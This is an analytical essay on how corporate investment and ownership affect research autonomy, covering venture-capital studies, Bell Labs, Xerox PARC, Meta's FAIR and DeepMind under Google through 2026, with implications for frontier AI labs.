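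Half of the programmes lasted four years or less, and about 27% lasted more than ten. Active investment lasted no more than three years in 46% of them. Programmes that lasted eight years typically went four years in a row without a new investment. Ma often had to date a programme's end from its last investment, so some may have lasted longer than recorded. Neither the success rate of a programme's start-ups nor a change of chief executive explained how long it lasted.

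A corporate investor may therefore tolerate a particular failure without being committed to a start-up for long. A parent that closes its venture programme can keep its shares in the start-ups it has funded and continue working with them. But those start-ups may have to find their next round of funding elsewhere, and other investors may wonder why a well-informed shareholder is not contributing.

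A lab faces a similar risk if its corporate partner invested because the partner's own AI research was behind. The more the partner learns from the lab, the sooner it may be able to do without the lab. Microsoft's decision to train its own frontier models fits this pattern, although it still has strong commercial reasons to support OpenAI. A lab that wants a long commitment should therefore negotiate it early, while the partner still needs its help.

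### Fear of imitation

Founders fear losing the knowledge that a parent company gains from their start-up, because to raise money they have to explain their invention to a company that may be able to copy it. In *Limitations to interorganizational knowledge acquisition* (2009), Gary Dushnitsky and Myles Shaver studied which start-ups accepted corporate investors. Start-ups were less likely to have an investor from their own industry if patents gave weak protection there, and more likely to if protection was strong.

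Riitta Katila, Jeff Rosenberger and Kathleen Eisenhardt concluded in *Swimming with Sharks* (2008) that technology start-ups took the risk of taking on a corporate investor when they needed money or manufacturing that a large company was best placed to provide. Start-ups were also more willing to do so when they could protect themselves by keeping secrets or waiting until their technology was further along.

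If the founders with the most to lose avoid corporate investors, the corporate-backed start-ups in the patent studies are the ones least likely to be harmed by the investment. The average result would then be too optimistic for a lab that needs a partner's chips too badly to refuse its money.

Other studies find harm among start-ups that accepted corporate investment. In *Who Takes You to the Dance?* (2015), Emily Cox Pahnke, Katila and Eisenhardt studied young makers of surgical devices and found weaker innovation with corporate investors than with independent funds. They attribute this partly to how large corporations make decisions. Medical instruments belong to one of the industry groups in which Chemmanur and colleagues found the clearest gains from corporate investment, so a difference in industry alone doesn't explain the conflicting results. In *Dumb money or smart money?* (2020),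 Huang and Madhavan combined the results of earlier studies and concluded that corporate money is "not without cost" for start-ups.

### When a corporate investor does harm

The stage at which a company invests may explain some of the disagreement. Wang used data on 1,941 corporate funds and about 62,000 start-ups to separate the effect of the investment from the choice of start-up. To do this, Wang used changes in the cash that the fund's parent company earns from businesses unrelated to the start-up. When that cash increases, the fund has more to invest, but the start-up's prospects shouldn't otherwise be affected. Wang combined these changes with predictions of which start-ups each fund would choose.

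On average, corporate investment made a start-up less likely to fail and more likely to go public. When Wang accounted for how much money the start-up had raised that year, the effect on failure was no longer statistically significant, but the effect on going public remained. Money alone may therefore keep a weak start-up alive, while the parent company's other help matters more to a strong one.

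The results were the opposite for start-ups that took corporate money before their Series A round, usually the first large round of venture capital. They became more likely to fail and less likely to go public. They also produced fewer disruptive patents, but only in areas related to the parent's market. Disruptive patents are those in fast-changing fields that tend to replace existing technology. Later investments led to more patents outside the parent's market. Wang suggests that early investors can buy a larger share and have more time to influence a start-up's plans. The benefits were also smaller when the fund was one of the industry's most active corporate investors.

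The direction of these effects is more believable than their size. Taken literally, Wang's main estimate implies that a corporate investment raises the chance of going public by 287 percentage points, which is impossible. The predictions of which start-ups a fund would choose also depend partly on the start-ups' records, such as patent growth. Wang controls for several of these characteristics, but omitted ones could still distort the result.

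Kim and Park (2017), in *Two Faces of Early Corporate Venture Capital Funding*, also found that early corporate funding made start-ups less likely to go public, but that it increased their innovation. This does not necessarily contradict Wang, because a start-up could produce more patents overall while dropping the few ideas that threaten its investor. Counting patents could therefore miss the harm that matters most to competitors and customers.

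Zhang found no sign that parents had pushed the start-ups that failed into riskier work. Those start-ups were already further from the parent's technology when it invested, and they did not move away from it more than other start-ups did. This is some evidence that parents didn't cause the failures in this way, but it doesn't show whether parents discourage research that would compete with their own products.

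David Benson and Rosemarie Ziedonis studied 61 leading corporate investors in *Corporate venture capital and the returns to acquiring portfolio companies* (2010). When these companies bought start-ups they had funded, their shareholders lost money on average, although the same companies did well when they bought other start-ups. Benson and Ziedonis suspect overconfidence or poor oversight of the people running the venture programmes. The study measures shareholders' returns, not research, but it suggests that companies don't reliably learn what a lab is worth by investing in it for a few years. According to Ma, fewer than a fifth of corporate investors bought any start-up they had funded.

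### How far this applies to frontier labs

The investments in these studies are tiny compared with those in frontier AI. Wang estimates that Alphabet's venture fund put an average of about $15 million into its 120 deals in 2021. Amazon's planned investment of $50 billion in OpenAI is more than 3,000 times as large. A fund with many small stakes can let one start-up fail without much harm to the fund's parent company, whereas Microsoft would lose a lot of revenue if OpenAI failed. Microsoft therefore has a strong reason to keep OpenAI in business, but it may be less patient with research that doesn't bring in revenue.

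Most of the start-ups could also replace their corporate investor more easily than a frontier lab can replace a partner that supplies its chips, because the investor usually provided a small part of their money, along with advice or access to customers. A chip supplier can stop a line of research even without a vote on the lab's board. But a large lab with several suppliers has far more bargaining power than a two-year-old start-up.

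Many of AI labs' corporate partners also sell competing models. If technological fit makes corporate investors useful, these partners should be among the most helpful, because they understand the lab's work and have the right equipment. But they also have the most to gain from copying that work. Dushnitsky and Shaver found that start-ups avoided investors from their own industry when intellectual property protection was weak. AI labs are closer to this case because they protect many of their methods through secrecy.

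Chemmanur and colleagues found no advantage from corporate investors among software and internet firms. This could be because patents are a poor measure of software innovation, or because software start-ups had less need of a large company's equipment and expertise. A frontier lab produces software but needs a lot of specialised hardware, so it is unclear whether it would benefit from corporate investors as drug and electronics firms seem to.

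The evidence applies best to new labs in which a large company is one investor among many. Discovery Loop is unusually rich for a new company, but like the start-ups in these studies, it had independent funds lead its first round. Those funds want the lab to succeed even if it takes customers from Google. Wang's results on early investment suggest the main danger is that the lab will gradually lose projects that compete with the corporate investor's products, which could happen even while its total output grows.

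## How much autonomy corporate research laboratories have kept

A corporate investor can influence a young firm's research only indirectly, but a company that owns a laboratory can cancel its projects or replace its director at any time. Even so, some companies have kept promises of research freedom that no court would have enforced, and have done so for a long time. The two most famous examples are Bell Labs, which belonged to the telephone company AT&T, and Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC).

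### Bell Labs and Xerox PARC

AT&T set up Bell Labs in 1925 and ran most of the American telephone system until 1984. Regulators let it charge enough to cover its costs, usually including research, and earn a return on its investment. Its local telephone companies paid AT&T a small percentage of their revenue, and AT&T spent part of that on research. *Killing the Golden Goose*, a commentary on the decline of corporate research, argues that AT&T and IBM could afford huge laboratories because they had monopolies.

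If a company with competitors spends $100 million on research that leads nowhere, its shareholders lose most of the money, because the company can't easily raise its prices to recover it. A regulated monopoly can add much of the cost to its customers' bills. AT&T was such a monopoly, so it gave up little by waiting for Bell Labs to produce results, and it kept collecting money for telephone calls even in years when the lab discovered nothing.

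Even so, most of the staff at Bell Labs developed equipment to order. Scientists in the much smaller research department could choose their own problems, but usually within fields that managers had picked. Mervin Kelly, who had run the department, wanted a replacement for the vacuum tubes in telephone equipment and set up the group that invented the transistor in 1947.

The scientists also had more freedom over their time than over expensive equipment. In 1969 AT&T pulled out of a joint project to build an operating system, and managers then refused to buy a large computer for another attempt. Ken Thompson wrote the first version of Unix on a small, little-used machine. An AI researcher who may study anything but can't get the chips for a large training run is in a similar position.

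Xerox opened PARC in 1970 and funded it with profits from its copiers, which patents protected from competition. Within a few years, PARC's researchers had built a personal computer with windows and a mouse, the laser printer, and Ethernet, a way of linking computers.

| | Bell Labs | Xerox PARC |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid | Telephone customers, through prices that regulators approved | Xerox headquarters, from copier profits |
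| Who chose projects | Managers chose the fields, and research scientists chose problems within them | PARC's researchers and the managers of its laboratories |
| How results reached products | AT&T's factories made equipment for AT&T's own network | A separate product division had to take an interest |
| What ended the arrangement | The break-up of AT&T in 1984, then competition | Competition in copiers, then disputes with management |

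PARC's freedom did not ensure that Xerox used the lab's inventions. Xerox put the windows and mouse into an office computer in 1981, but at more than $16,000 it sold poorly. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2018), in *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, note that Apple and Microsoft got most of the benefit, and that companies are especially likely to miss out when a discovery has little to do with their main business. The laser printer supports this explanation, because it had much in common with a copier and became a very large business for Xerox.

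Some of PARC's inventors left because they wanted people to use their work. Robert Metcalfe, a co-inventor of Ethernet, left in 1979 and founded the networking company 3Com. John Warnock and Charles Geschke founded Adobe in 1982 after Xerox kept their page-description software secret. These researchers had been free to invent, but Xerox held the residual control rights, so it decided what happened to the results. An independent laboratory could have offered the same inventions to another company.

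Both arrangements weakened once the owner faced more competition. AT&T lost its local telephone companies in 1984, and in 1996 it put most of Bell Labs into a new equipment maker, Lucent, which had to pay for research from its sales. Lucent made deep cuts when sales collapsed a few years later. Xerox agreed in 1975 to license its copier patents to competitors, and Japanese companies took much of the market. Robert Taylor, who ran PARC's computer science laboratory, resigned in 1983 after a dispute with PARC's director, and many of his researchers followed him. Xerox donated PARC to the research institute SRI International in 2023.

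### Autonomy from divisions and from the chief executive

Bell Labs and PARC had a great deal of autonomy from product divisions but still depended on the executives who approved their budgets. When a laboratory gains autonomy from one of these groups, it often loses autonomy from the other.

Suppose a project costs 10 and would be worth 4 to each of a company's five divisions. The company would gain from it, but no division would pay for it alone. A central laboratory with its own budget could fund it.

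However, a central laboratory has only one sponsor. If every sponsor has a one-in-ten chance of withdrawing in a given year, the central laboratory has a one-in-ten chance of losing all its money. A laboratory funded equally by five divisions loses the same share of its budget on average, but if the divisions decide independently, the chance that they all withdraw in the same year is one in 100,000. In practice, the difference is smaller, because a recession could make all five divisions cut back together.

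Argyres and Silverman (2004), in *R&D, organization structure, and the development of corporate technological knowledge*, asked whether central control of research also leads to different inventions. They expected a central laboratory to coordinate work across divisions more easily and to search further from the company's existing technology. Companies with central control produced inventions with a larger and broader effect on later technology, but the evidence that these inventions also drew on a wider range of earlier technology was weaker. Yang, Criscuolo and Silverman (2022) cite another study that found centralised companies got more patents per dollar spent on research and development (R&D).

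These comparisons don't prove that central control caused the difference, because a company that already wants to do broad research has more reason to set up a central laboratory. Argyres, Rios and Silverman (2019) acknowledge that the earlier studies found only associations between structure and innovation at one point in time.

The head of a central laboratory also needs an incentive to choose projects well. In the late 1980s many American companies shrank their central laboratories and tied research managers' pay more closely to the company's results. According to NBER's *Incentives to R&D Directors Improve Corporate R&D Performance*, the National Science Board, which advises the US government, complained in 1992 that companies were putting current customers ahead of longer-term goals.

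Lerner and Wulf (2007), in *Innovation and Incentives*, tested this with confidential pay data. Where the head of research had authority over R&D across the whole company, more long-term pay, such as share options, was associated with more patents, and with patents that were more original and more heavily cited. Short-term bonuses had no clear relationship with innovation. This fits Manso's argument for rewarding late success.

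Lerner and Wulf also looked at the pay of other senior managers, because successful companies might give all their managers more shares. They concluded that the link with the research head's pay was probably real, but they couldn't tell whether these heads chose better projects or hired better people. Either way, the result suggests that giving the research head shares in the parent company could partly solve PARC's problem, because the head then gains when the company uses an invention, even if no product division can give the laboratory orders.

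### The wider retreat from research

Research declined at many companies beyond those with famous laboratories. Arora and colleagues counted scientific articles by employees of 4,608 listed American companies from 1980 to 2006. Many newer companies published little or nothing, which explains a large part of the fall in publication. But companies that had already published in the early 1980s also cut back, by about 25% per decade. Their articles in leading journals fell by about 35% per decade. Across the companies that published, articles in the least influential journals hardly declined.

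Investors also seemed to value science less. Among companies with established research programmes, each additional article was associated with about $900,000 of extra market value in the first decade, but only $295,000 by the end of the second. The market value associated with patents did not fall. The figures for articles also reflect the skilled scientists and good university contacts of companies that publish a lot, so they don't measure what a single article was worth.

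Secrecy alone probably doesn't explain why companies published less research. Some of the decline may reflect a shift from publishing to patenting. In 1989 IBM began requiring its scientists to earn 25–50% of their performance points through patents. Its articles fell from 1,212 in 1992 to 602 in 2006, while its patents rose from 853 to 3,626 a year. But if companies had kept doing the research and only stopped publishing it, buyers should still have paid extra for firms with scientific ability. Arora and colleagues studied 26,884 acquisitions and found that the extra price associated with a firm's publications fell almost to zero.

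Patents went on citing recent research, so science was still useful to inventors. But large companies could increasingly get ideas from universities and start-ups instead of employing scientists themselves. *Killing the Golden Goose* puts more blame on the belief that companies should be run for their shareholders. Stock market pressure alone can't explain the decline, however, because Arora and colleagues found that private European companies reduced their publishing about as fast as listed ones.

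In their data, scientists at firms acquired between 1985 and 1996 published about as much in the three years after the sale as in the three years before. For acquisitions between 1997 and 2004, scientists' publications fell by about a third of the average. Patenting by acquired firms rose after the earlier acquisitions and did not change after the later ones.

Publications did not fall after the earlier purchases, which suggests that a change of owner alone is not enough to reduce open research. They probably fell after the later purchases because those buyers were cutting back their own science and treated their new scientists the same way. However, the study compares each firm only with its own past, so differences between the firms bought in the two periods could also have contributed.

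### Open research at FAIR

Meta's research laboratory, FAIR, is a closer comparison with an acquired AI lab because Meta built it instead of buying it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, started it in December 2013 with the AI scientist Yann LeCun, who had worked at Bell Labs. FAIR's stated purpose was to advance AI through open research. *Meta's AI research lab is 'dying a slow death,' some insiders say* (Goldman, 2025) quotes a former researcher who said that people could pitch a project in any field to their manager "and just do it". Meta still benefited from FAIR's work, using it to recognise people in photos and detect hate speech.

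Meta moved FAIR into its virtual reality division in 2022, and many researchers left. FAIR then developed Llama, a language model anyone could download, which made Meta a serious competitor in generative AI in 2023. Within six months of the Llama paper's publication, more than half of its 14 authors had left. Many of the departures reportedly followed a fight over computing power with another Meta research team.

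Despite Llama's success, a product group took over the model from FAIR after Llama 2, and in January 2024 Meta put FAIR and that group into a single organisation. Former employees told Goldman that open-ended research then lost resources to products and that FAIR got less computing power than the product teams. Meta declined to discuss how it divided computing power, but said that closer links between the teams improved coordination and sped up decisions, and that FAIR's long-term work would eventually help it build better products.

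Goldman spoke to seven former employees, who may have been less happy than the people who stayed. Not all of them objected to the change. William Falcon, who did some of his PhD research at FAIR, called its early years a "honeymoon period" and said a return to products was natural. Erik Meijer, a former Meta researcher who had worked outside FAIR, argued that companies should give universities unconditional funding for basic research and keep their own laboratories close to their products. LeCun said that a separate product group would free FAIR to concentrate on long-term research.

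### The 2025 reorganisation and after

In June 2025, two months after researchers criticised Llama 4, Zuckerberg put FAIR into a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs. He appointed Alexandr Wang, the former head of the data company Scale AI, as Meta's chief AI officer in a memo obtained by Fortune (2025). Wang wrote in August that Meta needed to organise around research, products and infrastructure, according to ETCentric's *Meta Superintelligence Labs Continues to Restructure Groups*. The American Bazaar reports that Wang wanted FAIR to be an "innovation engine" that supplied research for the company's large training runs. FAIR now had to supply another team, although LeCun still led its long-term work. SiliconANGLE's *Yann LeCun's exit highlights tensions in Meta's shifting AI strategy* (2025) notes that LeCun began reporting to Wang instead of the chief product officer.

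Meta also made FAIR's researchers go through an extra review before publishing. Huang and Weinberg, in *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir*, report that this upset some of them. LeCun considered stepping down in September, partly because Meta had named someone else chief scientist of the new organisation, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules*.

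In October Meta cut about 600 jobs at FAIR and in its AI product and infrastructure teams. Nusca (2025) reports in *Meta cuts 600 AI jobs as it hires more* that Wang told staff a smaller organisation would need fewer conversations to reach a decision and would give each person more responsibility. R&D World adds that people inside Meta considered the AI unit "bloated" and described FAIR and the product teams as competing for computing power. These reasons could justify a smaller organisation but don't explain why Meta spared TBD Lab, the team that trains its large language models, and kept hiring for it. Meta was also moving people from open-ended research to its main models.

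LeCun announced in November that he would leave to start a company. The Decoder reports that he had struggled to get money for basic research and had lost influence, and that political differences with Zuckerberg may have contributed to his departure. He had also long doubted that large language models could reach human-level intelligence, while Meta was spending billions on them. Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025) reports that Meta planned to work with the new company. Meta could therefore benefit from LeCun's research without funding all of it, and LeCun no longer needed Meta's approval to pursue it.

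FAIR still existed in mid-2026 as one of four groups in Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to the encyclopedia entry *Meta Superintelligence Labs*. Meta kept the first model from Superintelligence Labs, Muse Spark, proprietary in April, but in September *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) described the Muse family as open source. Outside researchers also continued to use Meta's earlier open models. Meta's July 2026 post *Reimagining Independence* describes how the University of Pittsburgh uses some of them in robots that assist disabled people. Meta has not published figures on how many of FAIR's current projects its researchers chose themselves.

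Other AI researchers at Meta have left soon after arriving. In June 2026 Meta hired the founders and other staff of Virtue AI, a safety start-up, and parted with them about three months later. A Meta spokesperson told Gold (2026, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*) that the arrangement "didn't work out as planned". According to Jeon (2026, *Meta Dismisses AI Safety Experts Three Months After Hiring Them*, in Korean), the company blamed a clash of working styles and said its safety research would continue.

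### Acquisition or corporate ownership

AT&T, Xerox and Meta built their laboratories themselves, so a laboratory can lose its autonomy without being acquired. If researchers at an acquired AI lab lose freedom a decade after the sale, the sale may not be the cause.

A laboratory can also turn towards products without being owned by a large company. Goldman compares FAIR with OpenAI, which began as a non-profit research laboratory and made this turn after the success of ChatGPT. Research at both laboratories became commercially urgent. In Aghion and Tirole's theory of authority, an owner watches such work more closely.

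Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so shareholders could not have forced him to change FAIR. He did not need their agreement to support open research for years, or to stop supporting it.

An acquired lab has more independence to lose than one founded inside a company, but an acquisition could give its researchers more protection at first. The leaders of an independent lab can demand written terms before they sell, as DeepMind's founders did with Google. FAIR's researchers never had a similar chance to bargain as a group, because Meta owned the lab from the start.

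### When autonomy lasted

Laboratories kept their autonomy longest when their owner had a secure income that did not depend on the research. AT&T had this until 1984, and Xerox had it while patents protected its copiers. But money alone was not enough to preserve autonomy, since Meta reorganised FAIR while its advertising business was still highly profitable.

AT&T also had less to gain than Meta from taking control of its scientists' best ideas. In 1956 it settled an antitrust case by agreeing to stay out of most businesses other than regulated communications. When its researchers later created Unix, AT&T could not build a computer business around it and had little reason to move them into commercial work. Meta faced no similar restriction on turning Llama into a product.

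The range of the owner's business mattered too. A national telephone network could use advances in materials, mathematics and computing, so AT&T had a good chance of benefiting from whatever its scientists chose to study. Arora and colleagues suggest that companies have less reason to fund open-ended research when they concentrate on fewer businesses.

Finally, freedom cost Bell Labs little, because only a minority of its staff had it and many of them needed little more than a salary and modest equipment. At FAIR, researchers who chose their own projects competed with product teams for chips. A large technology company today may have the steady profits and wide range of products that helped Bell Labs, but it has much more to gain by redirecting its AI researchers. They are most likely to keep their freedom on projects that need few chips and are still far from a product.

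## DeepMind under Google's ownership, 2014 to 2026

DeepMind's founders built their lab before they sold it, so unlike FAIR's researchers they could bargain over the terms of the sale. Google has owned the lab since January 2014, longer than any other large company has owned a frontier lab it bought. The table lists the main changes in control alongside the lab's best-known results.

| Period | Who ran the research | Best-known results |
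|---|---|---|
| 2014–2017 | DeepMind's founders, with Google's money | AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol (2016) |
| 2018–2022 | Still the founders, though Google took over the health team and refused legal independence | AlphaFold predicted the shapes of proteins (2018 and 2020) |
| 2023–2024 | Demis Hassabis, a co-founder, at the head of a merged lab that built Google's main models | The first Gemini models |
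| 2025 to July 2026 | Koray Kavukcuoglu increasingly ran Gemini, from California | Gemini 3 took the lead (November 2025), then Gemini 3.5 Pro ran late |
| Since August 2026 | Kavukcuoglu, reporting to Google's chief executive | Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first (October 2026) |

The lab did outstanding work under both loose and tight control. But its aims also changed, from achieving scientific firsts to building a competitive product, and there is no common measure for comparing a scientific result like AlphaFold with a model's place in a ranking.

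### What the founders negotiated

Google has never disclosed what it paid for DeepMind, but reports put the price at $600–650 million. Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded the lab in 2010, and it had no product to sell. Hodson wrote in *DeepMind and Google* (2019) that Hassabis did not need to sell, because the lab had cash and he planned to fund research by designing games. Hassabis had closed an earlier games company in 2005, and the plan would have had to grow a great deal to cover DeepMind's later losses, which were £282 million in 2017 alone.

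The founders wanted Google's money and computing power without giving up control. Under the deal, DeepMind stayed in London as a separate entity. According to Hodson's source, the two sides also signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which gave an ethics board control of any core AGI technology DeepMind might create. All three founders reportedly sat on that board.

With this agreement, the founders tried to divide control with Google even though Google was buying the whole company. They could not list every future decision in a contract, but they partly got round this by agreeing on who would make the decisions, not what they would be. However, the agreement covered only a technology that did not exist yet, and like the AGI clause in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI, it depended on an event that experts might never agree had happened. Google kept the residual control rights over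 everything before that event, including budgets, chips, staff and publications.

For its ordinary research, DeepMind therefore depended on Google's goodwill and on its own staff. Hodson reports that many employees felt closer to Hassabis than to Google. If Google had pushed him out, some might have gone to Facebook or Apple.

DeepMind's founders and early employees had to stay for several years to collect all their money from the sale to Google. A source told Hodson that Alphabet had pushed back the date when the founders would be paid in full by two years. Hassabis's shares were probably worth around £100 million. Payments that depend on staying can keep people at a lab without rewarding new ideas.

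### Free to choose the research

For several years Google rarely overruled the lab. Google provided equipment as well as money, and AlphaGo ran on Google's own AI chips when it beat Lee Sedol in 2016. In 2017 DeepMind charged other Alphabet companies £54 million for its services but spent £200 million on staff. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), which draws on an interview with Hassabis's biographer Sebastian Mallaby, credits Google's cash with letting the scientists do open-ended research with less worry about revenue.

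Hassabis could even neglect commercial work. From late 2015 DeepMind held talks with the asset manager BlackRock about using AI to trade in financial markets. It later put more than 20 people on the idea without BlackRock, but Hassabis was more interested in other things and the project faded. He told staff to look for problems so important that solving one could win a Nobel Prize, and he and John Jumper shared the 2024 prize in chemistry for AlphaFold. DeepMind gave the program away to scientists, and it has never brought Alphabet significant revenue.

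These years support the view that real authority matters more than ownership. Google had bought every share, yet the people who knew the research best chose what to work on. Google could afford to allow this because DeepMind's losses were small beside its own profits, and Larry Page, then head of Alphabet, was sympathetic to DeepMind's aims. These reasons explain Google's restraint better than Aghion and Tirole's theory, which would expect an owner to hold back when it knows too little to interfere. Google already had a strong AI lab of its own, Google Brain, which could have judged DeepMind's projects.

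Google did step in once DeepMind had a product and customers. DeepMind's health division, which Suleyman led, had built an app called Streams that warned doctors when a patient was getting worse. By the end of 2017 the division had agreements with four large groups of British hospitals, and Suleyman had set up a panel of outsiders to review its work. In November 2018 Google created its own health division and took over the Streams team, and the panel ended. In Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein's model, it is also better to direct researchers more as their work gets closer to a product. But the researchers in the model expect this direction and ask for higher pay, whereas DeepMind's health staff had joined a lab that promised independence.

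### The search for legal independence

Hassabis did not want to rely on goodwill, so when Google reorganised itself under Alphabet in 2015, he tried to make DeepMind a separate company within the group, as Google's self-driving car project later became. In 2017 he and other leaders told staff at a retreat in Scotland that they planned to break away from Google. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind* (Singh, 2021) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that Alphabet ended talks on DeepMind's independence in April 2021. DeepMind's proposals had included a partial spin-out and a legal structure of the kind non-profit groups use. Instead, a board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

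Alphabet's executives had argued that AI was too strategically important to let go, and that DeepMind, unlike the car project, had only one customer, Google. Hart and Moore's yacht example somewhat supports the second argument. But DeepMind had one customer largely because Google owned it, and the talks with BlackRock suggest that an independent DeepMind could have found other customers.

AlphaFold 2, which predicted many protein structures almost as accurately as laboratory experiments, appeared in 2020, while DeepMind was still negotiating with Google for legal independence. Research of that quality therefore did not require legal independence. But the hope of independence may have helped, because researchers who expected to break away had less reason to worry about what Google might do later.

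The refusal also fits Aghion and Tirole's theory of authority, because control of the lab had come to matter more to Google. In 2014 Google could promise independence without giving up much. By 2021 AI had become more valuable, and Google would have given up much more by making a promise that a court could enforce.

### The merger with Google Brain

In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which used the Transformer, a design Google researchers had published five years earlier. Google's managers saw ChatGPT as a threat to the company's search business. In April 2023 they combined DeepMind with Google Brain and put Hassabis in charge. Pichai and Hassabis told staff in *Google DeepMind* that a single team backed by Google's computing power would make faster progress. Jeff Dean became chief scientist, and his first task was to help lead development of the models that became Gemini.

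Hassabis later gave a more specific reason, telling Fortune (2026) that even Google lacked the computing power for two frontier projects at once. This is the clearest support in DeepMind's history for ownership by the acquirer. Google could make its two labs share chips, as in Stein's account of winner-picking, whereas independent labs would each have kept their own and trained competing models.

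Owning both labs allowed Google to merge them, but it did so only after nine years, in response to a competitor's success.

The merger gave Hassabis more formal authority inside Google but made his lab less separate from it. A year later, Pichai announced in *Building for our AI future* that all the teams building large models would move into Google DeepMind, to put the work that needed the most computing power in one place. In October 2024 the team behind the Gemini app joined too. This made the lab responsible for one of Google's most important products, although its founders had sold it partly to avoid dealing with products. In *The AI opportunity*, Pichai (2024) expected the move to get new models into the app faster and improve the feedback researchers received.

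*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a former engineer who said that people who arrived at DeepMind before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google."

### Tighter rules on publishing

The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review of papers and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive work in generative AI. According to Nolan's summary, studies that revealed commercially useful methods or exposed weaknesses in Google's products became especially hard to publish. DeepMind replied that it was still committed to publishing and that the new policies would let its teams keep contributing to research elsewhere.

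Hodson found in 2019 that some researchers already needed several layers of approval before submitting a paper. DeepMind said then that it worried careless publicity about AGI would frighten people. By 2025 it was worried about competition, and the Transformer had shown how much a rival could gain from a published paper.

Google's ownership only partly explains this change, since former OpenAI staff have complained of similar limits there. But Google has a search business to protect, so it loses more when a paper helps a rival than a small lab with few products would. Researchers therefore probably lost more freedom under the rules than they would have at an independent DeepMind that sold little.

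### Gemini's lead and its delays

In November 2025, two and a half years after the merger, Google released Gemini 3, which outperformed every rival. DeepMind had built it as an acquired lab under much closer direction than before. OpenAI's managers declared a "code red", an emergency effort to catch up. Mallaby told Axios that the big surprise was how effectively Google and Hassabis had hit back.

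Google presented Gemini 3.5 Pro in May 2026 and promised to release it in June. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, reports that Google missed that date and another in July. By early August, Google had lost its lead, and its strongest released model ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs on an index run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models.

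Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the cause was a failure to prioritize coding. One of them said that in the summer of 2025 Google had been preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat, while rivals worked on models that write software. If that is right, Google's existing business led it to focus its research on the wrong problem. The economic models mostly leave out this risk. In Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein's model, for example, the owner always knows which approach is practical.

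*Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026) gives a fuller account, based on seven people who knew about Gemini's development. Two blamed a shortage of computing capacity and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders, which left areas such as coding with too few resources. Four said Google's bureaucracy made it release models more slowly than its rivals. Google declined to comment to Cai on these claims, but a spokesperson told Nolan that the company needed to improve at coding and was working on it.

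These accounts weaken the strongest argument for acquisition, which is access to computing power. Google designs its own AI chips and owns the data centres that hold them, so DeepMind should have been the last lab to run short. But Google's cloud business also wanted the chips for paying customers, and the two units argued over them. OpenAI and Anthropic pulled ahead even though they get much of their computing power through contracts.

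Micah Hill-Smith, who runs Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that Google could do very well in AI without having the best model, because it also has chips, a cloud business and products people already use. For OpenAI and Anthropic, he said, having the best model is close to a matter of survival. An acquirer's other income can therefore let a lab survive its mistakes, but it may also make correcting them less urgent.

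### The reorganisation of August 2026

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis gave up daily control of Google DeepMind and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. He continued to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Kavukcuoglu, who had worked at DeepMind for 13 years, took over as senior vice president. On the same day, Jeff Dean and three colleagues left to found Discovery Loop. A Google spokesperson told Axios that the two moves were unconnected (*Google's AI leadership shuffle*).

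Much of the real authority had already shifted before the reorganisation. Hassabis had handed the management of Gemini to his deputies soon after the project began in 2023, two of Cai's sources said. Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025) describes how Google made Kavukcuoglu its chief AI architect in June 2025. In that role he reported to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, while still reporting to Hassabis as DeepMind's chief technology officer. He also moved to California. Some leaders in London then lost influence over Gemini, according to one of Cai's sources. After the reorganisation, Kavukcuoglu no longer reported to Hassabis and had the final say on major decisions.

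Sergey Brin has no executive post, but Cai reports that he used his standing as Google's co-founder to steer resources towards particular areas, such as AI that improves itself. An engineer told Nolan that Brin was "incredibly hands-on" and said they had never seen Hassabis walk around the Gemini area of the office. Google replied that Hassabis was often in the London office and regularly visited California. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Brin is an owner who has made the effort to become informed, which reduces the researchers' real authority.

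Google and some of its staff disagreed about what the change meant. Three engineers told Nolan that power was moving to Google's headquarters and that the lab was losing some of its separate identity, partly because nobody had replaced Hassabis as chief executive. The spokesperson denied that power was moving and said DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research autonomy. At a staff meeting the next day, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu said daily work would stay the same. According to two of Cai's sources, they also said several non-technical teams would move into the main company.

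Three of the sources said that staff under some of the leaders who left had unusual freedom to do research unrelated to training Gemini. Google did not immediately say what would happen to their projects. If those projects survive for a few years, Google's statement about autonomy will be much more believable.

Google's finances help explain why it tightened control when it did. In its July results, revenue had risen 24% to $120 billion. But spending on data centres and other equipment pushed its free cash flow below zero for the first time since it listed its shares in 2004, according to Semafor's *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*. Google has much more reason to direct DeepMind's research now that it uses a large part of Google's chips than when it was a minor expense. A Google executive told Semafor that the change should speed up AI development because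 Hassabis had not been focused on the work that most affected Google's competitive position.

### What Gemini 4 says about the change

Artificial Analysis put Gemini 4 Carbon first on its index on 28 October 2026, when only selected users had access. This was twelve weeks after the reorganisation, but the timing alone is weak evidence that the new structure was responsible.

But work on Gemini 4 began before the reorganisation. When Pichai and Hassabis announced the new structure in their August memos, Hassabis praised the progress on the model. SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu was already leading its development. The new structure could have affected the last stages, for instance by settling arguments over chips, but it could not have produced the research the model depended on. Some of that research probably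 came from people who had since left.

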